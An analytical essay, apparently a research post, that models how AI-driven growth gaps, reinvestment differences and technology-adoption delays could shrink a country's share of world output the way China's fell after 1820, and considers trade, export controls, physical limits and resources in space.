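The only estimates that reach 20 points assume that machines can do all or most human work and that people invest heavily in more machines. None reaches a gap of 100 points, which would need better production methods as well as complete automation.

### Measured growth so far

Measured growth is far below these rates. The US economy grew by 2.4% in 2025, according to a Forecasting Research Institute figure cited in Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026). G7 labour productivity rose by an average of 0.6% a year between 2014 and 2023, according to OECD figures reported by Conversable Economist.

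In September 2026, Korinek and colleagues described AI's effects on the labour market as still fairly muted, although measured use of AI had grown rapidly. They think this could mean either that the economic effects will remain small or that a much larger change is only beginning.

Slow growth so far is weak evidence against much faster growth later. In all three of the paper's scenarios, from modest to extreme, almost all the divergence comes after 2027, so the data for 2026 would look much the same in each.

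### Gaps between countries

A growth gap between countries would most likely arise because one has the technology and the other lacks it. Under the growth rule above, two countries with equally productive capital and the same reinvestment and depreciation rates grow equally fast, even if one starts out a hundred times larger.

Copying can close such a gap, and governments have found copying hard to prevent. Erdil and Besiroglu describe how Britain banned skilled workers from emigrating and manufacturers from exporting key machines during the Industrial Revolution. Smugglers still got workers, machines and blueprints out from the 1780s to the 1840s, and Britain eventually repealed the bans. But China went on losing share for another century, so being able to copy a technology is not enough to close the gap. The next section covers the years it takes to put a copied technology to productive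 use.

A country that copies the leader imperfectly has a smaller growth gap. Suppose it automates fully and reinvests 56% of its output, but poor roads and an unreliable power supply mean that each $100 of capital produces $40 a year instead of $50. It grows by 12.4% a year, compared with 18% for the leader. With that gap of 5.6 points, the country would take 42 years to match China's loss.

Some gaps in AI use are hard for countries to close by copying others. Alexander Bick and colleagues found that American workers are more likely than Europeans to use AI tools, and that countries where companies manage their staff better tend to use AI more, according to Conversable Economist. The resulting growth gaps are still small. Cunningham reports OECD estimates that the gains in several other G7 economies are up to 50% smaller than in the United States and Britain. If the leaders gain 1.3 points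 a year, a 50% difference is a growth gap of about 0.65 points.

### Gaps between owners

Differences in how much people reinvest can reproduce the whole fall in China's share of world output, even when everyone has the same technology. Suppose one group owns two thirds of all capital and another owns the remaining third, roughly China's share of world output in 1820. For both groups, every $100 of capital produces $50 of output a year. The larger group reinvests 56% of its output, so its capital grows by 18% a year. The smaller group reinvests 20%, which is just enough to replace what wears out, so its capital does not grow. After 13 years, the smaller group's share has fallen from a third to 4.5%.

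The smaller group consumes all of its net income but never draws down its capital, which most people would consider prudent. For a little over three years, it also consumes more per dollar of starting capital than the other group, the savers. After that, the savers' capital has grown so much that they consume more per starting dollar, even while reinvesting over half of their output.

Depreciation is the same for both groups and cancels out, so the growth gap is the difference between their reinvestment rates times output per unit of capital. Smaller differences matter too. The table keeps the savers at 56%:

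| Consumers' reinvestment rate | Consumers' growth | Growth gap (points) | Years for China's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 15% | 3 | 78 |
| 40% | 10% | 8 | 29 |
| 30% | 5% | 13 | 18 |
| 20% | 0% | 18 | 13 |

With these machines, the gap can never exceed 50 points, even if one group reinvests everything and the other nothing. If capital were more productive, the same difference in reinvestment would produce a larger gap. *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives the example of two equally large countries whose economies could grow by 80% a year. One saves everything and the other saves half, so their growth rates differ by 40 points. After two years, the first produces about twice as much as the second. With a gap that large, China's loss would take less than six years.

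A difference in saving between countries does not have to change where production takes place. If savers can invest abroad, they may build their factories in the country that saves less. That country could keep its share of world output while foreigners came to own most of its capital. Shares of world output are usually measured by GDP, which counts production in a country regardless of who owns the capital, so they would not show the change in ownership.

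People who live on wages and own no capital would be in the consumers' position without having chosen it. In Korinek and Suh's model, once machines can do everything, wages fall to the cost of using a machine for the same work and then stay flat, while income from capital grows by about 18% a year. Workers could escape by saving, but they would have to start from a reduced wage.

### Whether the reinvestment gap would last

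The obvious objection is that nobody would reinvest only 20% when capital earns 40% a year. In Korinek and Suh's model, high returns encourage saving so strongly that the household would end up with zero growth only if it discounted the future by 40% a year instead of 4%. Some people might be that impatient, but probably not the owners of a third of all wealth.

But a gap of the same size can open between two households that both save a lot. How much a household reinvests also depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as the household gets richer. Economists measure this with a number that is usually between 1 and 2, according to the research that *The AI Industrial Explosion* cites. At 2, the value Korinek and Suh use, the household reinvests 56% of its output and grows by 18% a year. At 1, it reinvests 92% and grows by 36%, so the gap is again 18 points. The estimates describe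 people on average and don't show how much individuals differ, but they do show that closing the gap would require savings rates to become more alike, not just higher.

Competition might push in that direction. *The AI Industrial Explosion* describes firms competing for market share and countries competing for power, where those that invest less soon fall behind. This gives leaders as well as laggards a reason to save more.

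Competition may also lower returns, though not necessarily on ordinary capital. Korinek and Suh expect computing power to earn very high returns only until there is enough of it, so an owner whose fast growth depends on scarce chips would eventually lose that advantage. When machines can do every task, however, adding more of them does not make each one less useful. If output per unit of capital did fall from 0.5 to 0.4, the growth gap between reinvestment rates of 56% and 20% would shrink from 18 points to 14.4, and China's loss would take 16 years instead of 13.

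Land and minerals are different because nobody can build more of them. In one version of Korinek and Suh's model, such resources earn a constant 10% of all income, however much capital others accumulate. A family that owned some of these resources could spend all the income from them and still keep its share of total income, as long as it never sold. The same scarcity would slow growth in the long run.

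Taxes could slow or stop the loss, depending on how the state uses the money. Suppose the state taxes the savers' net income at about 18%, and the savers still reinvest 56% of the rest. If the consumers receive and spend the money, they live better, but their share of capital still falls from a third to 4.5%, in about 17 years instead of 13. If the state invests the money in capital that belongs to the consumers, both groups' capital grows by 14% a year and the consumers keep their third.

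## What a delay in adopting technology does to the loss

The conversion table assumes that the laggard never gets the technology behind the leader's faster growth. If the laggard gets it late, the growth gap closes and the laggard's share stops falling. With a growth boost of 16 percentage points and a delay of ten years, the laggard's output falls by a factor of 4.95 relative to the leader's, compared with a factor of 10.4 for China in the Great Divergence.

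### Why the loss stops

Latham-Proença derives this result from two assumptions. The first is that AI adds a boost to the leader's ordinary growth, which builds up over some years and then stays constant. The second is that the laggard gets the same boost D years later. If ordinary growth is the same in both countries, only the boosts matter:

growth gap in year t = b(t) − b(t − D)

Here b(t) is the leader's boost in year t. The laggard's boost in that year is whatever the leader's was D years earlier, or b(t − D). When these yearly gaps are added up, all the boost that both countries have received cancels. What remains is the boost that the leader has received and the laggard is still waiting for:

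cumulative gap = the leader's boost, added up over the last D years

Once the boost has stayed at its final level B for D years, this sum is B × D. The leader's output has then grown by a factor of e^(B × D) relative to the laggard's, where e is about 2.718. From then on both countries grow equally fast, so the ratio of their outputs stays constant.

In the simplest case, the boost arrives all at once. The leader grows 16 percentage points a year faster for ten years, which adds up to a log gap of 1.6. The laggard then gets the same boost, and the two grow at the same rate from then on. By that point the laggard has fallen behind by a factor of e^1.6, or about 4.95.

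In the central case of Latham-Proença's note, the boost builds up over 15 years, as machines take over more and more tasks and growth rises to the 18% benchmark. The final factor is the same, but it takes 25 years to get there. The table follows from the note's equations:

| Year | Leader's boost (points) | Laggard's boost (points) | Growth gap (points) | Leader's relative gain so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
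| 5 | 2.4 | 0 | 2.4 | 1.04 |
| 10 | 10.2 | 0 | 10.2 | 1.40 |
| 15 | 16.0 | 2.4 | 13.6 | 2.66 |
| 20 | 16.0 | 10.2 | 5.8 | 4.40 |
| 25 | 16.0 | 16.0 | 0 | 4.95 |

Most of the loss comes after year 10, when the laggard has already started to adopt the technology. Its growth is rising by then, but the leader's is still much higher. The growth gap peaks in year 14 at just under 14 percentage points, short of the full 16.

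If every other country got the boost on time, a country with China's 1820 share of 32.9% would end up with 9% of world output, about what China had in 1913. It would then keep that share, because nothing in the model closes the gap. To recover, it would have to outgrow the leader later. Latham-Proença thinks this would require growth based on ideas that anyone can copy for free, since machines have owners and cost money to buy and ship.

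### How long a delay would match China's loss

A laggard's loss matches China's when the boost times the delay equals 2.34. The table gives the delay this requires and the factor by which a shorter or longer delay would reduce the laggard's relative output.

| Growth boost (points) | Delay that matches China's loss (years) | Loss from a half-year delay | Loss from a ten-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
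| 16 | 14.6 | 1.08 | 4.95 |
| 20 | 11.7 | 1.11 | 7.4 |
| 50 | 4.7 | 1.28 | 148 |
| 100 | 2.3 | 1.65 | 22,000 |

The delays for boosts of 20, 50 and 100 points are the same as the times in the conversion table. If the boost arrives all at once, a laggard falls behind at the full rate for as long as it goes without the boost. The conversion table can therefore still be read as showing how late a country would have to be to lose as much as China did. Whether any country would be that late is an empirical question.

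China's history fits the same formula with a delay of at least 130 years. Growth elsewhere was 1.8 percentage points faster on average, and by 1950 China had still not begun its own period of faster growth.

At a boost of 100 points, a half-year delay would cut a country's share of world output from 32.9% to 22.9%. The country would still keep more than two thirds of its share, whereas in the conversion table it loses most of its share within 2.3 years.

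The objection doesn't apply to growth gaps that come from saving. In those cases, both groups of owners already have the same machines, so the group that falls behind can't catch up by adopting them later.

### How long adoption has taken in the past

The best historical evidence on delays comes from *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (2017), in which Comin and Mestieri studied 25 technologies in 139 countries, from the mechanical spindles of 1779 to the internet. For each technology, they compared the curves of its use over time in different countries. Some curves have the same shape but start later. Comin and Mestieri call the number of years between a technology's invention and its arrival in a country the adoption lag. Other curves level off lower, which means the country uses the technology less even in the long run, after allowing for its income. They call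 this income-adjusted level of use the intensity of use.

The adoption lag averages 42 years across all technologies and countries. It ranges from 130 years for spindles to 6 for the internet. These figures overstate the delay that matters here, the lag behind the leading countries, because they count from the invention and the leaders also took time to adopt.

Latham-Proença instead measures the delay as the gap between fast and slow adopters (the countries at the tenth and ninetieth percentiles), which is 6 years for the internet and personal computers and 8 years for mobile phones. At a boost of 16 points, the slow adopter would fall behind by a factor of 2.6 to 3.6. Latham-Proença adds a few years because late adopters also use technology less, and settles on a delay of ten years, though it considers 15 and 20 years plausible.

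According to Comin and Mestieri, the intensity of use in non-Western countries averages 47% of the Western level. The true figure is probably lower, because the 47% in their table is the average for all countries. Excluding Western countries gives about 36%.

Over two centuries, the delay before new technologies reached non-Western countries shrank, but the gap in how intensively they were used widened. On the trends that Comin and Mestieri fitted, a technology invented in 1820 reached non-Western countries 42.5 years later than Western ones, while one invented in 1983 reached them only about three years later. The intensity of use in non-Western countries fell from 55% of the Western level for the 1820 technology to about 24% for the 1983 one.

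Comin and Mestieri then used a model of economic growth to work out what these trends did to incomes. Maddison's data show that the ratio of Western to non-Western income per person grew 3.9-fold between 1820 and 2000. Their simulations give these results:

| Adoption lags | Intensity of use | Growth of the income ratio, 1820–2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Stay as in 1820 | Stays as in 1820 | 2.1-fold |
| Shrink as estimated | Stays as in 1820 | almost none |
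| Stay as in 1820 | Diverges as estimated | 3.5-fold |
| Shrink as estimated | Diverges as estimated | 2.95-fold |

The first row has a fixed delay, so it can be used to check the formula. In the model, the Industrial Revolution raises growth from 0.2% to 2% a year, a boost of 1.8 percentage points. With a delay of 42.5 years, the formula gives a factor of 2.15, close to the simulated 2.1. This match is better evidence that the arithmetic is right than that the model describes the world, since both calculations assume that the boost eventually arrives in full.

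The second row shows why intensity matters more than arrival. A late arrival causes a limited loss, which a country can recover because it grows faster than the leader while its delay is shrinking. If intensity had not diverged, the shrinking delays would have undone nearly all of the damage by 2000. But a widening gap in intensity slows a country's growth for as long as it keeps widening. A country can get its first computers only a few years late and still fall further behind for decades if few of its factories and banks ever reorganize their work around them.

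Comin and Mestieri's measure of intensity covers everything that makes a country use a technology less than its income would suggest, from missing roads to interest groups that block it. They don't try to explain why intensity diverged.

### Whether delays shrink when technology speeds up

A ten-year delay seems too long if everything else happens ten or fifty times faster, and Latham-Proença's model gives a reason to expect shorter delays. In the model, a company automates a task once a machine can do it more cheaply than a person. The machine's cost, adjusted for quality, falls at a steady rate everywhere. Companies in poorer countries automate later because their workers cost less and their machines cost more, due to high interest rates, tariffs or unreliable electricity.

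Suppose a job in the leading country costs $80 by machine and $10 by hand. If machine costs halve every three years, the machine matches the cost of hand labor after three halvings, or nine years. In a poorer country, where the same job costs $160 by machine and $2 by hand, this takes 6.3 halvings, or 19 years. The poorer country's delay is therefore ten years, which is the note's central value.

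If machine costs halved every 1.5 years instead, the leading country would switch after 4.5 years and the poorer one after 9.5, so the delay would shrink from ten years to five. With the boost still at 16 points, the final loss would fall from a factor of 4.95 to a factor of 2.23.

However, a shorter delay reduces the loss only if the boost doesn't grow in proportion. If faster technology also doubled the boost to 32 points, the larger boost would offset the shorter delay, and the factor would be 4.95 again. The Industrial Revolution's boost of 1.8 points and delay of 42.5 years set late adopters back by a factor of 2.15. A boost of 100 points would have to reach late adopters within about nine months to keep their loss to that level.

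Some delays don't depend on the cost of machines. Latham-Proença points out that the historical delays come from technologies with ordinary payoffs, such as tractors and telephones. Much larger payoffs should speed up adoption where companies lacked only a good enough reason to invest. They may do little where a country lacks power stations, skilled workers or the dollars to pay for imports. They could even lengthen the wait if robot factories can't keep up with demand and sell first to countries with high wages, which can pay more.

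Rasmus Andersen, who writes the AGI Growth Atlas, raised a more basic objection after reading a draft of Latham-Proença's argument. Many countries never finished adopting earlier technologies, so their history doesn't look like a fixed delay. Two generations on, much of the world still hasn't fully adopted electricity or the effective use of computers. The few countries that did catch up mostly started with low wages, sold cheap manufactured goods abroad and reinvested the earnings. If AI automates that kind of work, other countries could lose that way of catching up.

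Latham-Proença lists the assumption of full adoption among the note's limitations, conceding that it is probably too optimistic. The assumption makes a large difference to the result. If each boost arrives all at once, the laggard's ten years after the leader's, and the laggard automates only 75% of the tasks that people do today, it then grows by 12.1% a year on the note's curve while the leader grows by 18%. With full adoption the loss would stop at a factor of 4.95, but here it keeps growing at 5.9 points a year and reaches China's 10.4 after another twelve and a half years. If the laggard automates only half of the tasks, this takes about seven years.

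Andersen's objection seems right to me as a matter of history, and it fits Comin and Mestieri's finding about intensity.

 The fixed delay is better suited to countries that already have the power supply, the factories and the trained staff.

### The lag between the leading AI countries

The closest thing to a fixed delay today is the lag between American and Chinese AI models. According to Epoch AI, every frontier model since 2023 has come from the United States, and Chinese models have reached the same level an average of seven months later, with a range of 4 to 14 months. Epoch AI also found that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trailed the best closed models by an average of four months in the first five months of 2026. These open-weight models included Kimi K2.6 from the Chinese company Moonshot.

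Other estimates compare scores at a single moment. Stanford's AI Index put the gap between the top American and Chinese models at 2.7%, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026). Bloomberg Intelligence found a larger gap, which averaged 10% to 15% over the previous year, then fell to 9% in May 2026 and 6% in June, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). By October the gap was around 3%, according to China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), though the Chinese state owns that newspaper. These percentages can't go into the formula, because a 3% difference in scores may correspond to a few weeks of progress or to many months.

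The lag may be growing again. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind, partly because of American export controls on chips and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on the output of a stronger one).

If the whole economy trailed by as much as the models do, the losses would be these:

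| Lag | Boost of 16 points | Boost of 50 points | Boost of 100 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.05 | 1.18 | 1.40 |
| 7 months | 1.10 | 1.34 | 1.79 |
| 9 months | 1.13 | 1.45 | 2.12 |
| 14 months | 1.21 | 1.79 | 3.21 |

None of these comes near China's historical factor of 10.4. Even at 100 points, the lag would have to be twice the longest that Epoch AI has recorded to reach it. A second Great Divergence between the United States and China would therefore require more than the present lag in models, such as a large difference in how widely companies use them or in how fast each country can build machines. The difference in building machines could favour China, which leads in robots, according to Caixin Global.

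### AI use in rich and poor countries

AI models reach rich and poor countries at almost the same time, since anyone with a phone and a connection can open a chatbot, but countries differ in how much people use them. Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025) measured this in *The Anthropic Economic Index report* using a million conversations from Anthropic's chatbot Claude. They divided each country's share of Claude use by its share of the working-age population, so a country with average use per working-age person scores 1.

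| Country | Usage index |
|---|---|
| Israel | 7.0 |
| Singapore | 4.57 |
| Indonesia | 0.36 |
| India | 0.27 |
| Nigeria | 0.2 |

A working-age person in Singapore used Claude about 23 times as much as one in Nigeria. If use in Nigeria doubled every year, it would reach Singapore's 2025 level in four and a half years, but Singapore's use would have risen further by then. Use was also narrower in some poorer countries. In India, more than half of it was for coding, compared with about a third worldwide.

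The index covers only one company's chatbot, and people in poorer countries may prefer cheaper ones. But Latham-Proença cites an International Monetary Fund study, based on data from Windows devices, which also found that the use of language models lags substantially in poorer countries.

Neither study measures the delay in productive use, which is the delay used in the formula. A student who asks a chatbot for help with homework counts as a user, but adds little to this year's GDP. The delay in factories and on farms is probably longer, because automating them takes expensive machines as well as software. Appel and colleagues find that AI is spreading unusually fast within rich countries. In the United States, AI took two years to reach a level of use that took the internet about five. They warn that if heavy users also gain the most productivity, AI could reverse the recent convergence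 between rich and poor countries.

### Whether a leader could withhold the technology

So far the delays have come from the laggard's side, but a leader might also try to lengthen them. *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* treats the spread of technology as the most serious objection to the idea that one country could, because copying is easier than discovering. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model partly on training techniques that American companies had developed. When OpenAI announced its o1 model, it published a graph showing that the model did better when it used more computing power to answer. Davidson thinks the graph alone made such models much easier to reproduce. Rivals can also train on the answers of any AI that a company sells access to, and take robots apart to see how they work.

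Davidson also argues that competition among AI companies could leave other countries with much of the gain from AI. Even very capable AI would need factories, raw materials and manual labor to produce most goods, and most of these inputs are outside the United States. American AI companies would therefore earn a great deal by selling their systems abroad. A German manufacturer could use American AI to redesign its factory and build better robots in Germany. If several AI companies competed for its business, the price would fall and the manufacturer might keep most of the gains. The robots would then build more robots in Germany, so production would stay spread around the world.

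This argument holds only if several companies sell AI. A single AI company could charge monopoly prices and keep most of the gains. It could also instruct its AI not to help customers copy its technology.

A government could also block the sales, but that would make the leading country poorer in the short run, even as it raised the country's share of future world output. Chinese competitors could also make the sales instead. Davidson therefore expects technology to spread widely unless the leader makes a large and well-coordinated effort to stop it. The effort might come from a small group that had seized power, or from an alliance that wanted to outgrow authoritarian states. Davidson is more uncertain about this than about any other part of the argument.

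Copying might also be slower than Davidson's examples suggest. If the leader's AI designs new machines in weeks while the laggard's human engineers need a year to understand each one, every copy will be out of date when it is finished. The laggard needs good AI of its own to copy at the leader's speed, so if the leader withholds AI, it would also delay the laggard's adoption of many other technologies.

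Export controls on AI chips are the current example of such an effort, and Davidson sees them as the possible start of a wider one. Judged by the lag in Chinese models, they have so far caused much less delay than a second Great Divergence would require. Even if they pushed Chinese models nine months behind, the delay needed to match China's historical loss would be about twenty times as long at a boost of 16 points, and three times as long at 100.

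The lag in models may understate the effect of the controls, because a country needs chips to run AI as well as to train it. A country with an excellent model but too few chips could adopt AI without delay and still be unable to use it in every office and factory. If the shortage limited it to automating half of the tasks that people do today, while the leader automated them all, it would grow by 7.7% a year on Latham-Proença's curve, against the leader's 18%. It would then match China's loss in 23 years, even with no delay. But the controls would have to keep working for all 23 years, which is long enough for a large country to learn to make its own chips.

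## What happens if growth accelerates or stops

The times so far assume that a growth gap reaches some level and stays there. If growth speeds up as an economy gets larger, the gap starts small and widens, and most of the loss comes at the end. If growth runs into a limit, the gap closes and the laggard may recover.

### Growth that speeds up with size

Size alone gave no advantage under the growth rule for fully automated economies. To accelerate, an economy also has to get better at making machines as it makes more of them. *The industrial explosion*, an essay on robots that build robots, explains that the number of robots grows at a constant rate if robot technology stays the same. The growth rate doubles if robots become twice as easy to make.

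Davidson calls this kind of growth superexponential. In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, the larger economy pulls away according to this equation:

Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − kY0t)

Here Y0 is output at the start, t is the number of years and k is a constant. The growth rate at any moment is k times output, so an economy that has doubled in size grows twice as fast. If two countries neither trade nor copy each other's technology, the larger one grows faster and its lead widens.

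Suppose the leader starts with an output of 1 and the laggard with 0.5, and k is 0.05. At first, the leader grows by 5% a year and the laggard by 2.5%.

| Year | Leader's output | Laggard's output | Ratio | Laggard's share | Growth gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 2 | 33.3% | 2.5 |
| 10 | 2 | 0.67 | 3 | 25.0% | 6.7 |
| 15 | 4 | 0.80 | 5 | 16.7% | 16 |
| 18 | 10 | 0.91 | 11 | 8.3% | 45 |
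| 19 | 20 | 0.95 | 21 | 4.5% | 95 |

The laggard's share falls from a third to 4.5%, almost exactly as China's did. The ratio rises 10.5-fold, compared with 10.4-fold for China. About 60% of the cumulative gap builds up in the last four years. If the growth gap had stayed at its initial 2.5 percentage points, the same fall in share would have taken 94 years.

The laggard's growth rises throughout, from 2.5% to 4.8% a year, so its citizens might think things were going well until quite late. The leader's output would become infinite in year 20, so the equation can describe growth only until something stops it.

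### Why a fixed delay no longer limits the loss

In the example, the laggard reaches an output of 1, the leader's starting level, in year 20. It follows the leader's path 20 years behind, so starting at half the size is the same as starting 20 years late.

A fixed delay leads to a fixed loss under a constant growth boost, but to a growing loss if growth accelerates, because the leader adds more output in each year that the laggard has yet to go through. Coefficient Giving's *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026), the companion post to Latham-Proença's note, compares this to two cyclists thirty seconds apart. When the road turns downhill, thirty seconds becomes a longer distance, even if both pedal equally hard.

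For two countries on Davidson's curve, the ratio has a simple form:

leader's output ÷ laggard's output = 1 + leader's current growth rate × delay

With a delay of ten years, the leader's output is 2.6 times the laggard's if the leader grows by 16% a year, and 11 times if it grows by 100%. With a delay of seven months, the average lag of Chinese AI models, the ratio is 1.6 at 100% growth. It would reach 10 only if the leader grew by about 1,500% a year, fast enough to double its output about every two weeks.

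Davidson's illustration gives a larger gap. In it, one economy is 50% larger than another and both grow by 3% a year, which puts the leader about 14 years ahead. If output eventually doubles every two years, 14 years contain seven doublings, and the leader's output is 128 times the laggard's. That ratio requires output to have doubled every two years for the whole 14 years. If growth has only just reached that pace on the accelerating curve, the ratio is about 6, because growth was much slower for most of the interval.

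Accelerating growth can widen the ratio between the leader's output and the laggard's even if output stays finite at every date. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) gives an example in which output equals e raised to the power t². A leader one unit of time ahead produces about 20 times as much as the laggard at t = 1, and about 150 times as much at t = 2.

### How strongly growth would have to accelerate

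Davidson's equation assumes strong acceleration, because each doubling of output doubles the growth rate. *The industrial explosion* estimates, from studies of how costs fall with production in related industries, that the number of robots would double between one and five times before their growth rate doubled. The equation is at the fast end of that range. This table repeats the worked example with weaker acceleration, again starting the leader at 5% growth:

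| Doublings of output before growth doubles | Years until the ratio reaches 21 | Increase in leader's output | Leader's final growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 20-fold | 100% |
| 2 | 35 | 75-fold | 43% |
| 3 | 51 | 310-fold | 34% |
| 5 | 82 | 5,700-fold | 28% |

With weak acceleration, the advantage of size is small and the laggard grows almost as fast as the leader, so both economies have to become enormous before the leader is far ahead. In the last row, the laggard's output rises more than 500-fold while it loses as much share as China did, and the Earth may not be able to support that much growth.

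### The trade objection

Because countries trade, growth depends on the size of the trading bloc rather than the size of each country, so even the largest country can fall behind if it stops trading. Suppose the United States, with 25% of world output, stops trading while all other countries trade freely with one another. Under Davidson's equation, the bloc grows three times as fast as the United States at first. If the bloc starts at 3% a year and the United States at 1%, the American share of world output falls to 10% after 25 years and 4.5% after 30.

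Davidson accepts the objection, so his argument requires a leader to have more than half of world output, the threshold used in the comparison with Britain. A leader above that threshold can keep trading while choosing only trades that preserve its lead.

But a bare majority gives very little advantage. A bloc with 60% of world output would have to grow 29-fold before the rest of the world had lost as much ground as China did. A bloc with 51% would have to grow 240-fold, while the rest grew 23-fold. The American alliance is close to this second case, since by Davidson's count it has only slightly more than half. Having more than half of world output is enough to win if growth continues forever, but it may not be enough to win before growth stops.

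Davidson also considers whether the members of such a bloc would trust each other. If 51 people out of 100 can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later outgrow the remaining 25. Fear of ending up among the 25 might keep the 51 from forming a coalition. Davidson thinks that a shared ideology could overcome this fear, and that the problem doesn't arise within a single country, where the government can stop half of the economy from breaking away.

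### The self-sufficiency objection

No country makes everything it needs. The most advanced chips, for example, require machines from the Dutch company ASML and many other foreign products. A country that stopped trading would have to rediscover how to make these, so real economies can't withdraw from trade and keep growing along the curve.

Davidson replies that the loss would be temporary. If a sudden break cut every country's output to a third, a country that had produced more than half of world output would still do so afterwards. It could also withdraw gradually, or use the threat of withdrawal to negotiate better terms. If output were doubling every week, a few weeks of slower growth would be a small loss compared with lasting dominance.

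The reply depends on how fast the economy is already growing. In Davidson's equation, cutting output to a third also cuts the growth rate to a third. An economy that had been growing by 100% a year would need two years to regain its old output. The recovery takes less than three weeks only if output had been doubling about once a week.

It also depends on everyone losing the same share of output. Suppose the leader has 60% of world output, and the break cuts its output to a third but everyone else's only to a half. The two sides then produce the same amount, and the leader has lost its advantage. Unequal damage seems likely to me unless the leader brings most of its suppliers with it, because a country that leaves the world market loses more suppliers than the countries that keep trading with each other.

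### How much growth the full loss requires

If the laggard's economy stands still, as China's nearly did, a loss like China's takes 3.4 doublings of the leader's output, whether they happen in 130 years or two years. The leader needs the same energy, land and metal either way, so a physical limit on the size of the economy stops a fast divergence at the same point as a slow one.

If the laggard is growing too, the leader's output has to grow less in total when the divergence is fast. Suppose the laggard grows by 2% a year. With a gap of 1.8 points, the leader's output has to double about seven times, because the laggard grows so much over 130 years. With a gap of 20 points, it has to double only 3.7 times.

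Most physical limits apply to the whole world. If a third of the world economy stands still while the rest grows 10.4-fold, world output rises about sevenfold, or 2.9 doublings. The next table compares this growth with several estimates of what the Earth could support, assuming energy and material use grows in proportion to output.

| | Multiple of today's level (approximate) | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
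| Oil reserves largely used up | 4 | 2.0 |
| Iodine and cesium reserves used up by solar panels | 6 | 2.5 |
| World output after a loss like China's | 7 | 2.9 |
| Tin reserves used up by solar power systems | 56 | 5.8 |
| Solar power from all land | 330 | 8.4 |
| Highest estimate for solar power on Earth | 3,000 | 11.6 |

*The AI industrial explosion, part 1* estimates that building a fourfold larger economy would largely exhaust oil reserves. Coal is plentiful, but burning it on this scale would be catastrophic for the climate. Metals are less of a problem. Over the first several doublings, mines for copper, nickel, lead and zinc would need two to three times as much equipment for the same output, which would slow growth by about two percentage points out of 79.

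An oil shortage would slow the leader but not stop it. According to *The AI industrial explosion, part 4*, the maximum growth rate of an automated economy falls from 115% to 48% a year if it switches to electricity from today's solar panels. These panels take over a year to produce the energy used to make them, partly because manufacturers build them to last decades. Thin panels built to last only one year could produce the energy used to make them in days.

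The rows for iodine, cesium, tin and land assume such panels, and the shortages in the table may be avoidable. Iodine is available from seawater at a higher cost, and other panel designs should work without cesium. Whether there is enough copper is harder to judge. Covering all land would take 5.3 billion tons of it, which is more than three times the resources that part 4 lists but less than the 6.6 billion tons that MacAskill and Moorhouse count when they include undiscovered deposits.

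MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate, more optimistically, that people could use a hundred times as much energy as today by capturing the sunlight on less than 2% of the oceans. But their calculation assumes strong sunlight and no losses in the panels. At the output per square kilometer implied by part 4, the same area would supply about 16 times today's energy. Even that is more than twice what a loss like China's requires.

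The highest estimate, in Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), is rough and leaves out human constraints such as regulation. By MacAskill and Moorhouse's figures, today's energy use equals about 0.01% of the sunlight that reaches Earth, so a 3,000-fold increase would take nearly a third of that sunlight, and little of the natural world would survive.

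Fusion power would need much less land, but it would heat the planet. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that Earth would warm by about 25°C if fusion produced half as much power as the sunlight falling on it. By the same physics, using 100 times as much energy as today would add only about 1°C.

Physical limits therefore probably wouldn't prevent a first loss on China's scale, but they could prevent the more extreme scenarios in Davidson's argument. The 51% bloc case would require world output to grow about 130-fold, which would take solar panels on about 40% of all land. The case with the weakest acceleration would require almost 4,000-fold growth, beyond even Forethought's estimate.

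### Whether followers catch up when growth levels off

A loss caused only by delay disappears if the growth boost is temporary, a future Latham-Proença calls "the fade". The cumulative gap returns to zero once the leader's boost has been over for the length of the delay.

Suppose AI adds 16 points to the leader's growth for 20 years and then nothing, and the laggard gets the same boost ten years later. By year 10, the laggard has fallen behind by a factor of 4.95. It stays that far behind until year 20, when the leader's boost ends. The laggard then grows 16 points faster for ten years and by year 30 has regained its original position relative to the leader. Like the earlier result for a fixed delay, this assumes that the laggard eventually adopts the technology in full.

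The same thing happens if technology reaches a ceiling. Davidson expects that a leader with 90% of world output would eventually run out of things to invent, and that other countries would then catch up by copying. A historical parallel is Asia, whose share of world output recovered after 1950.

However, catching up in technology doesn't necessarily restore countries' old shares of world output. If every country has the same machines and sunlight is the main limit, each country's output depends on how much area it controls for solar panels. The United States has about 6% of the world's land, much less than its current share of world output. A leader confined to its own territory could therefore end up with a smaller share than it had before AI, which would give it a strong reason to acquire more territory, or something equivalent, while still ahead.

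### Resources in space

The largest unclaimed resource is sunlight that misses the Earth. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches us. Forethought estimates that solar power in space could supply a billion times the maximum energy people could capture on Earth, or 30 more doublings. A country that took most of this energy during a temporary lead could keep its advantage even after everyone else caught up in technology.

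Davidson considers two ways countries might divide the resources of space. If they divide them in proportion to their output, a leader with 90% of world output gets 90% of the resources. Its share doesn't rise, but a temporary lead becomes permanent. If the first country to arrive can take nearly everything, even a leader with 60% of world output might end up with more than 99% of the resources. Davidson leaves open which is more likely. Other countries would have good reason to resist a leader that tried to take everything, though the leader might win them over with a credible promise to respect their sovereignty.

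MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that the first to arrive in space could keep its lead because latecomers would still have to lift everything out of Earth's gravity, while the leader could build with material already in space. They cite Russia as a precedent. It increased its territory 50-fold between the mid-1500s and 1900, partly thanks to better weapons, and kept most of it through later upheavals. Russia is a poor precedent for output, though, because it still has about a ninth of the world's land but produces only around 2% of world output at market exchange rates. Area would matter more in an economy that ran mainly on sunlight.

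A leader could also secure lasting assets on Earth. MacAskill and Moorhouse mention mineral deposits, patents, solar farms on the high seas and the best sites for power stations. Such purchases could start long before large-scale industry in space was possible, and many would be legal.

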